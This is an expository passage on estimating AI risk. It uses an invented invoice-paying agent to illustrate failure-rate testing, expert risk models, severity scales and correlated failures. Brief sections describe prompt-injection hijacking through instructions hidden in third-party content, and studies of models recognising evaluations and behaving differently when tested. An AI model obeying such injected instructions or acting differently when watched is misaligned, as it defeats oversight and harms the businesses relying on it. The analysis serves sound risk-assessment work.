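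The method gives unreliable estimates if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the real model produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. For example, an altered invoice agent might send many payments to wrong accounts but almost never pay an invoice twice. Most estimates would then leave out double payments, and an occasional estimate would be far too high because a single double payment had so much weight.

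*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a related approach for models trained to avoid a particular failure. One of its models had learned to compare passwords without leaking information through timing. A batch of 2,000 runs typically contained no mistakes, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate of it.

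Their method compares the model's token probabilities before and after that training, then reverses the change and keeps going past the starting point until failures are common. At one such setting, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The researchers use the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how fast the failure rate changes as the reversal gets stronger, then extend the trend back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. The method estimated rates of about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 graded runs, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

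A factor of three still matters to the finance director, because one wrong payment in 100,000 is one every 50 days, and three times that rate is one every 17 days. Both methods also need access to the model's token probabilities or internal activations, which a customer of a hosted service may not have. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing estimates of this kind have no guarantee of accuracy, unlike the binomial bound. These estimates are probably most useful for deciding where to test more, or for showing that a failure is more common than a failure-free test suggested.

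Another approach concentrates on the riskiest inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which may be small but is rarely zero. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate this probability, p, for each of, say, 1,000 test queries.
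2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as the top one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

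For the invoice agent, the company could run 1,000 test invoices many times each and forecast the failure rate on the worst invoice among the next 100,000, about 50 days' work. But the fitted line depends on ten invoices and may change if the company draws a different 1,000. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. Their forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the number of queries tested.

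### What testing cannot show

Two papers published in 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. In one, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered what can be inferred from a clean test record when there is no other evidence. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, the chance that a system with n clean trials gets through another m is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is about a half, hence the rule of thumb that a system has about even odds of repeating its clean record. By this formula, after 3,000 clean tests the invoice agent has about even odds of getting through the next day and a half without a wrong payment, and about a 0.4% chance of getting through a full year.

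Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that ordinary statistical testing of life-critical software would take impossibly long, and that models that extrapolate from a falling failure rate don't avoid the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, for aircraft, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

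Butler and Finelli also ruled out combining several separately written programs as a way to avoid this testing. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand cases will fail on the same case once in a million only if their failures are independent. Proving independence at that level takes as much testing as proving the one-in-a-million rate directly. The same applies when a company uses a second AI model to check the first.

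A company paying invoices does not need the reliability of an aircraft, but it can still reach the limit of what testing can show. The earlier target of one failure in 39,000 invoices gives a 5% chance of a wrong payment on any given day, and showing that the system meets it takes about 117,000 tests without a failure. Showing that the chance is no more than 5% over 100 days takes about 11.7 million, which is 16 years of invoices.

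Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the amount of testing needed by adding evidence about how the system was built. It starts from a stated confidence that the system has no faults, then assumes the worst case for how often a faulty system would fail. Bloomfield and Rushby say that with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely, whereas testing alone supports only even odds of another n.

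After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next 30,000 payments is at least 96%, even in the worst case. The worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in 12,000 payments, because it has a good chance of escaping the tests and then appearing in the next 30,000 payments. The chance of no failure was already at least 95% before any tests, so almost all of the assurance comes from the prior confidence.

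That is a serious obstacle for AI, because Bloomfield and Rushby do not think anyone can justify such confidence in a trained model. The method better suits the account check around the invoice agent, because the check is a short conventional program that an engineer can read in full. Where a prior is justified, they suggest extending the claim in stages, first showing enough for a year of limited use and then counting that year's failure-free record as evidence for the next. Philip Koopman objects to doing this on tests and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and accept that early users bear more risk. For the model itself, the company needs other evidence, such as expert judgement and incident data.

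### Whether the rate will hold in use

So far we have assumed that the test invoices are a fair sample of the real ones. If they are not, more testing only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on the test invoices, which may differ from the rate on real ones. Srivastava therefore wants every failure probability to be stated with the distribution of inputs it applies to.

The failure rate in use is the average of the failure rates for each type of input, weighted by each type's share in use. Suppose the agent handles all 3,000 test invoices correctly, and 30 of them are credit notes. The upper bound on the failure rate for credit notes alone is 9.5%. At 20 credit notes a day, that allows about two errors a day. If a new supplier raises the number to 100 a day, it allows nine or ten, although the test result is unchanged. The company can prepare for this by testing extra credit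 notes, estimating their failure rate separately and weighting it by their share in use.

Tests can also overstate how often a system fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates on conversations that the company chose because earlier models had handled them badly, and warns that these rates do not represent average traffic.

Attackers change the inputs on purpose. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23%. A fraudster who could send 1,000 invoices containing such instructions, each with an independent 0.21% chance of working, would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each failure. Some of OpenAI's tests account for this by using attackers that adjust their strategy to the model's replies, and the model succeeds only if it resists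 all n allowed attempts. The invoice company should likewise report the number of attempts alongside any success rate against fraud.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of commercial models, the newest scored highest.

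These results measure whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of all six models examined, which is some evidence that models represent the difference even when they aren't asked about it.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and measured bias fell in almost every model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. The two results are compatible, because an explicit note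 from the user is a much stronger cue than a model's own suspicion. The second paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

For a routine task such as paying invoices, the effect may well be small, but the company can't assume so. Copies of real invoices are safer test material than made-up ones, such as an invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly €1,000. The company could also check a random sample of live payments to see whether the failure rate in use matches the rate in the tests.

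### Relying on published benchmarks

A company without the money for its own tests may use published benchmark scores instead. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined how far such scores can support a real decision. They read the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 precautions against them. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, rates whether a benchmark is comprehensive, intelligible, consistent, correct and useful over time.

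Each failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that lower either. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this failure mode a severity of 0.8. The benchmark AILuminate restricts how often developers can run it, which cuts the likelihood by 0.7 and earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande has no such restriction and earns none.

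All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk on at least one of the five qualities. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement of severity and likelihood. When five of them separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, which is moderate agreement by the usual statistical measure. BenchRisk also relies on public documentation, so a benchmark can lose points for precautions that its makers took but did not describe. Even a benchmark with a high score would not measure how often the invoice company's agent fails, because it tests a different system on tasks other than the company's invoices.

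## Estimating likelihood where testing cannot reach

Tests give the invoice company a usable failure rate only if it can draw a fair sample of what the agent will face, and for some harms it can't. The number of fraudsters who try to cheat the agent depends on how much they expect to gain, which test invoices don't show. Whether stolen money is recovered depends on the recipient's bank. If a corrupted update from the model's provider made thousands of companies' agents pay the same criminals at once, there might be no earlier case to count.

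For harms that testing cannot reach, analysts break the path to harm into steps, look for evidence on each step, and ask experts to estimate the rest. The nuclear industry has long used this approach. Two recent proposals adapt it to AI, one using probabilities and sums of money and the other using broad bands.

### A risk model in six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the first proposal, which has six steps:

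1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a measurable sign of AI capability for each quantity, usually a benchmark score.
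5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for the annual loss.

The underlying formula is

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Its most fully documented example is a ransomware attack in which a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, copies and encrypts the firm's data, and demands payment.

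In the baseline, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success does about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each stage, such as 60% for getting in and 50% for running the gang's own code once inside. The chance at each stage assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, as in an event tree.

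The damage figure is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for the ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Even these baseline figures are uncertain. One source put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 and another at $3.9 million, perhaps partly because firms in the second reported on their most serious attack.

As a check, the team scaled its estimate up to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year in ransoms. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, had reported $813 million for 2024. This is some evidence that the baseline is about the right size overall, but it does not confirm the separate inputs, because twice as many attempts with half the chance of success would give the same total.

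### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

No data show how a benchmark score relates to the chance that a real attack succeeds, so the researchers asked experts to estimate the relationship for two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Its tasks have no natural order of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank them in four ways and merged the rankings.

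The organisers then asked how likely a gang with full access to an AI system would be to get in if a given task were the hardest that the system could reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten). Repeating the question for increasingly difficult tasks gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to the probability that the gang gets in.

To use the curve, the team had to place real AI systems on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 42 Cybench tasks, so the team treated it as able to solve the 20 easiest. The 19th task was the hardest of those with an estimate, so the team used that estimate.

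The BountyBench conversion was cruder. The best system on record had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added those ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task until adding another rank would exceed that total. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and the 15th would bring the sum to 120, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

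The table shows the resulting estimates for the ransomware scenario. "AI of October 2025" means a system with the best benchmark scores the team had at that time.

| Stage of the attack | Baseline, with plausible range | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest task used from each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% | 77% |
| Running the gang's own code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% | 60% |
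| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data and disabling backups | 80% (60–90%) | 82% | 84% |

The other four stages (exploring the network, collecting data, controlling the malware remotely and sending the data out) already had baseline chances of 85% or 90%. The team did not ask how AI would change them, because there was little room for an increase.

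Some links between benchmark and stage are weak. Neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so the team used Cybench, partly because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang could encrypt the data. Several experts found it hard to say whether an AI system good at hacking would also be good at negotiating. They also disagreed about whether AI would bring in more gangs. One argument against was that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, since LockBit had required a deposit of one bitcoin.

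### How far to trust the experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The procedure, called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), has experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and revise them alone, after which the organisers combine the results. For each quantity and benchmark task, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lay within the range. One scenario required 50 such sets of answers from each expert.

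A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. Murray and colleagues could not check this because the true values are unknown, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to have taken little account of how far they were from their colleagues, although the whole group could also be wrong. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was three times lower than the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

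Human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The AI columns in the table above also come from these simulated specialists.

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system (see the second row of the table), which makes little sense if the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can.

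### What the simulation produced

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high estimates together instead of averaging them with other experts' lower ones. After 100,000 runs with the simulated experts, the annual losses for the ransomware scenario were as follows.

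| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most common value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves the hardest task used from each benchmark | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. That range covers only uncertainty about the average annual loss, so the loss in a single bad year could exceed it.

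The $103 million cannot be compared with the $102 million baseline to judge the effect of AI, because the baseline multiplies the most likely value of each input, which can give a very different answer from a simulation. For the AI of October 2025, multiplying the most likely value for each stage gives a chance of success of over 10%, but the most common value in the simulation is 1.6%. Murray and colleagues compared the average simulated loss with and without AI. By that measure, the AI of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing.

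In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect. Part of the apparent fall may therefore come from how they expressed uncertainty.

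The risk model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not adapt. To estimate residual risk, a developer would have to account for the probability that an attacker gets past its safeguards. Murray and colleagues say the method could include this factor, but they left it out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading models. The factor should apply only to the increase in risk from AI, since attackers who fail to get access can still attack without it.

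### Bands with written assumptions

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) puts less weight on exact numbers. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that includes fault trees and event trees, to estimate the risk of rare accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft. These methods usually rely on failure data for each component. An AI model has no comparable components, and its behaviour can change with fine-tuning or a new release. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

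Their assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Murray and colleagues describe the result as a ten-level matrix, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic. The likelihood comes from a short chain:

chance of the harmful scenario = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance of harm, if someone misuses it.

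The two methods also find scenarios differently. Murray and colleagues start with types of attack that have happened before and remove the unrealistic ones. Wisakanto and colleagues work through a list of what the system can do, what it knows, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. As Jackson and colleagues explain, assessors consider the hazards of both competence and incompetence in each area, tracing paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. The second method is more likely to find new scenarios, but Murray and colleagues warn that it could produce an overwhelming number. A workbook combines the ratings into a "risk report card".

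Suppose the invoice company expects 100 attempts a year to get a false invoice paid. It estimates that 20% get past the supplier check, that the agent pays 30% of those, and that the bank fails to recover the money in half of those cases. That makes three expected losses a year. At €40,000 each, the finance director would get an expected annual loss of €120,000. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 20 to 500, that figure would range from €24,000 to €600,000.

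With bands, the same judgement might be "one to ten losses a year, of €10,000 to €100,000 each", or €10,000 to €1 million in total. A new supplier check that lets through half as many false invoices would cut the detailed estimate to €60,000. It would not change the band, because the number of losses would fall from 3 to 1.5, which is still between one and ten. The detailed estimate is better for deciding whether the new check is worth its cost, while bands are better for sorting a long list of risks or when nobody can defend a figure such as 30%.

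Written assumptions are useful with either method. If the company has recorded that its estimate depends on the bank recalling payments reported within a day, it will know which number to revise when the bank changes that policy.

### What incident records can supply

Records of past incidents are an alternative to expert opinion, but they give a failure rate only if the number of uses is also known. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. It does not record how many times people used AI in those years, and the rate per use rose only if use grew by less than 55%.

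The share of incidents that reach the database can also change, for example if journalists cover AI more closely or victims recognise its role more often. In the table below, the recorded counts are real and everything else is invented.

| Invented assumptions | Incidents per billion uses, 2024 | Incidents per billion uses, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows from 100 to 120 billion, and every incident is recorded | 2.3 | 3.0 | Up 29% |
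| Use grows from 100 to 300 billion, and every incident is recorded | 2.3 | 1.2 | Down 48% |
| Use grows from 100 to 120 billion, and the share recorded rises from 10% to 20% | 23.3 | 15.1 | Down 35% |

In the last row, the true number of incidents falls from 2,330 to 1,810 while the recorded number rises. Legal duties to report incidents would make the records more complete, but someone would still have to count the uses.

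Jackson and colleagues describe further problems. Developers may publicise successes and leave out failures, and sources often disagree about how much damage an incident caused. It can also be hard to tell what part AI played, since public lists of software vulnerabilities typically do not record it. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will become harder to find recent attacks without AI to serve as a baseline.

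Incident records are still good evidence that a type of harm can happen, and they often show how. An account of a fraud at another company may reveal a scenario that the invoice company had missed. The invoice company's own records are more useful for estimating rates, because it knows how many invoices it has paid. If it discovers that 73 of the 730,000 payments it made in a year were wrong, the rate of discovered errors is one in 10,000, and the true rate is at least that high.

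### Objections and replies

The 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote it, so some of the criticism comes from the people who developed these methods.

Adding detail to a risk model can create false precision, making the model look more accurate when the extra steps rest on the same thin evidence. It also adds correlations to estimate. Five quantities have ten pairwise correlations, and ten quantities have 45. Most current risk models assume that the quantities are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

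Murray and colleagues reply that numbers are easier to correct than words. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing changes, the model was probably wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute. That is a good reason to publish the estimates, but they are still too imprecise for some decisions. A regulator with a limit of $100 million could not tell from a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion whether the risk was acceptable. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest using them to set priorities.

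Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total loss but the same answer on which safeguard reduces it most, and that answer may be all a decision-maker needs. The shared answer is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or benchmarks.

A second objection is that few people know both AI and the relevant field well, and the nine experts in the cyber study were those who happened to accept an invitation. The modellers use structured questions, practice exercises and group discussion to reduce bias. In one test, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that one reviewer could spot planted errors, but not that experts can predict the effects of AI systems that do not yet exist.

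Some workshop participants suggested using people with strong forecasting records instead, though it is unclear how well they would do on such technical questions. Simulated experts are cheap, but they are built from the same kind of technology whose risk they estimate. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems could give biased answers and want humans to oversee the process.

Perhaps the most serious problem is scenarios that nobody has listed. Leaving them out makes the total too low, so workshop participants thought many current estimates might best be read as lower bounds. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection favours familiar attacks but think that new kinds probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months. That judgement becomes less convincing over longer periods. A lower bound can still help a company choose between safeguards, but it cannot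 show that the total risk is below a limit.

These disputes are hard to settle because the worst events have not happened, so there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions. Researchers can test parts of a risk model, for example by measuring how much AI improves novices' performance on a hacking task. Jackson and colleagues also propose keeping a list of assumptions and updating the estimates when an assumption fails or a much more capable AI system appears. The invoice company could do this on a small scale by counting the attempted frauds it detects. If it predicted 100 attempts a year but found 60 in the first three months, it should revise the estimate without waiting for the annual review.

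## Estimating how severe the harm can be

The expected-loss equation also uses the average severity of the harm that failures cause. To estimate it, the company has to choose a scale for each type of harm and find out how bad the worst cases are. The second step is harder, because a few very large losses can make up much of the average and tests may never produce such a loss. The figures for the invoice agent are again invented.

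### Choosing a scale

The company can average dollars lost or hours of outage, but injuries usually need ordered levels instead. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which examines whether language models repeat doctors' mistakes, uses the World Health Organization's five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Each class has a written definition so that different raters can apply it consistently. Severe harm, for example, must involve symptoms that need life-saving or other major treatment.

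Severity levels can't be meaningfully added when they only rank harms, because a ranking doesn't show how much worse one level is than another. If one system causes ten harms at level 2 and another causes a single harm at level 5, adding the level numbers gives 20 for the first system and 5 for the second, so the first looks worse. But if a level 1 harm counts as 1 and each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the totals are 100 and 10,000, and the second looks far worse.

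Converting all harms to money would avoid this problem, but it doesn't work well for rights. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, that a possession can be worth more to its owner than its market price, and that freedom of expression has no natural price. They suggest ranking such harms instead. Courts already do this when, for instance, they decide in a particular case that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business.

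Srivastava lists twelve categories of harm, from physical safety to reputation, and does not allow assessors to put a price on non-monetary harms and add them to financial losses, or to offset a harm the organisation has prohibited with business benefits. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies likelihood by impact and adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and setting to produce one composite score. A single score is convenient for sorting a long list of vulnerabilities, but very different risks can get the same score, just as two very different agents both got a safety score of 0.99. The invoice company would do better to list each type of harm separately and add up only the financial losses.

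### Reversibility, reach and duration

Payment shortfalls of the same total can cause very different amounts of harm. A small supplier that is $20,000 short may be unable to pay its staff, while if 200 suppliers are each $100 short, most will only be annoyed. The company should therefore record how many people a harm affects, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it.

| Harm | Scale | Reach | Duration | Can anyone undo it? |
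|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company loses money | Dollars | The company | Until the bank returns the money, if it does | Often, until the recipient withdraws the money |
| A supplier goes unpaid | Days without the money | One supplier per error | Until the company pays | Yes, unless the supplier has gone out of business |
| The agent sends one supplier's bank details to another | Ordered levels | Everyone whose details were in the message | Open-ended | No |

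Srivastava treats any irreversible harm as high-consequence, even if its severity is otherwise low. Safeguards don't change this label, because it describes what could happen if they failed. His framework sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those that software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that nobody can reverse. For example, drafting a payment has no outside effect, and software can cancel a queued payment. Once the payment leaves the bank, getting it back takes effort and may be impossible.

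Small harms can also add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. An assessor who rates each post separately would find almost no harm. Similarly, a supplier that receives every payment three days late for a year may suffer more than an assessor would estimate from one late payment.

The company also needs to compare the harm with what would have happened without the agent. Suppose the agent makes two wrong payments a day, averaging $500 each, while the clerks used to make five, averaging $150 each. The agent makes fewer mistakes, but they cost $1,000 a day instead of $750, an extra loss of $250 a day. Old records may be misleading if the invoices have changed since, so it would be fairer to assign invoices at random to the agent or the clerks over the same period.

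### When rare cases make up much of the loss

The $500 average hides a wide spread. Of the agent's wrong payments, 99.9% cost $300 on average and 0.1% cost $200,000:

mean loss = 0.999 × $300 + 0.001 × $200,000 ≈ $500.

About $200 of that, or two fifths, comes from one case in a thousand. Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when extreme cases are common enough to affect the total this much.

A sample of 100 wrong payments has a 90% chance of containing none of the $200,000 losses, since 0.999^100 is about 0.90. The average is about $300 in a sample with no such loss and about $2,300 in a sample with one, so a sample of 100 is unlikely to give an average near $500. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one large loss, the company would need about 3,000 wrong payments, which would take about four years at two a day.

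It is better to estimate the large losses separately. The company can look at its biggest invoices, its payment limit and frauds at similar companies, then estimate how often the agent could cause a loss that large. These estimates also show how much a safeguard would reduce losses. If a limit on each payment reduced the rare losses from $200,000 to $50,000, the mean loss would fall to about $350, although a sample of 100 would probably show no change.

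Four measures describe different parts of the spread. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table assumes that every ordinary wrong payment costs exactly $300.

| Measure | Definition | Invoice agent | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The average over all cases, weighted by probability | $500 per wrong payment | Budgeting, and deciding whether a new check is worth its cost |
| Value at risk at 99% | The loss that 99% of cases do not exceed | $300 per wrong payment | Setting aside enough money for all but the worst cases |
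| Expected shortfall at 99% | The average loss in the worst 1% of cases | $20,270 per wrong payment | Judging how bad the worst cases are |
| Stressed loss | The loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible | $1 million, if a faulty update misdirects all 2,000 payments in a day | Checking whether the company could survive it |

Of 1,000 wrong payments, the worst ten are one that costs $200,000 and nine that cost $300 each. Expected shortfall, the average of these ten losses, is $20,270. Value at risk is $300, and it would still be $300 if the largest loss were $20 million, whereas expected shortfall would rise to about $2 million.

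Both tail measures require a credible estimate of how often large losses happen. If there isn't one, Srivastava recommends relying instead on stress scenarios, which don't need a probability. He requires at least one such scenario for every high-consequence harm, even if the expected loss is low.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause a much larger loss, about $100 billion in direct damage. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the industry consider the company's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how likely such a catastrophe is.

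### When many failures have the same cause

Insurance works because independent losses average out. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, expects to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a $20 million reserve is enough in more than 99% of years. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the remaining year. The same reserve would cover only 2% of that bill.

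AI makes the second case more plausible because one model can serve thousands of organisations, and a faulty update can give all of them the same error on the same day. In a study described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen concludes that insurers can probably cover errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures that hit many organisations at once are much harder to insure.

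Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen a wrong answer at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

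Some of this agreement may arise because any model is likely to give certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. It scored shared errors on a scale from 0, meaning no more than chance would produce, to 1, the maximum. It also measured how similar the models' writing was by how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. Pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared errors, and pairs with the least similar scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore roughly halve the excess of shared errors, but it doesn't remove it. The study is observational and did not test whether combining dissimilar models makes a system more reliable.

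Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a calculation based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change the estimate.

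The pattern also appears outside exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven AI systems on medical cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option on nine of 11 multiple-choice cases. The sample is small and includes only hard cases, but a doctor might want a second opinion on such cases.

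Shared judgements can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently and at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may overstate the harm.

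None of these studies measures financial losses across companies. In November 2026, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warned that losses could be correlated even when companies use different providers (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). The warning draws on 50 expert interviews, according to Levi's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, so it is informed opinion. Different products may be built on the same model or similar data, and their errors may go unnoticed until many customers complain at once. The invoice company should therefore ask its suppliers which models they use before counting a second product as an independent check.

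### Harm that grows until containment

Some harm is complete almost as soon as the error occurs. If the agent sends one supplier's bank details to another, the recipient has them once they open the message. Finding the error within a minute may prevent the next one, but it can't undo the disclosure.

Other harm grows until somebody contains it. In the simplest case,

severity = immediate loss + loss per hour × hours until containment.

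If a faulty update misdirects every payment, the agent makes 250 wrong payments an hour over an eight-hour day. At $500 each, the company loses $125,000 if it stops the agent after one hour and $1 million if it stops it at the end of the day. A single severity figure for this kind of failure therefore depends on the containment time, and the company should state the time it used.

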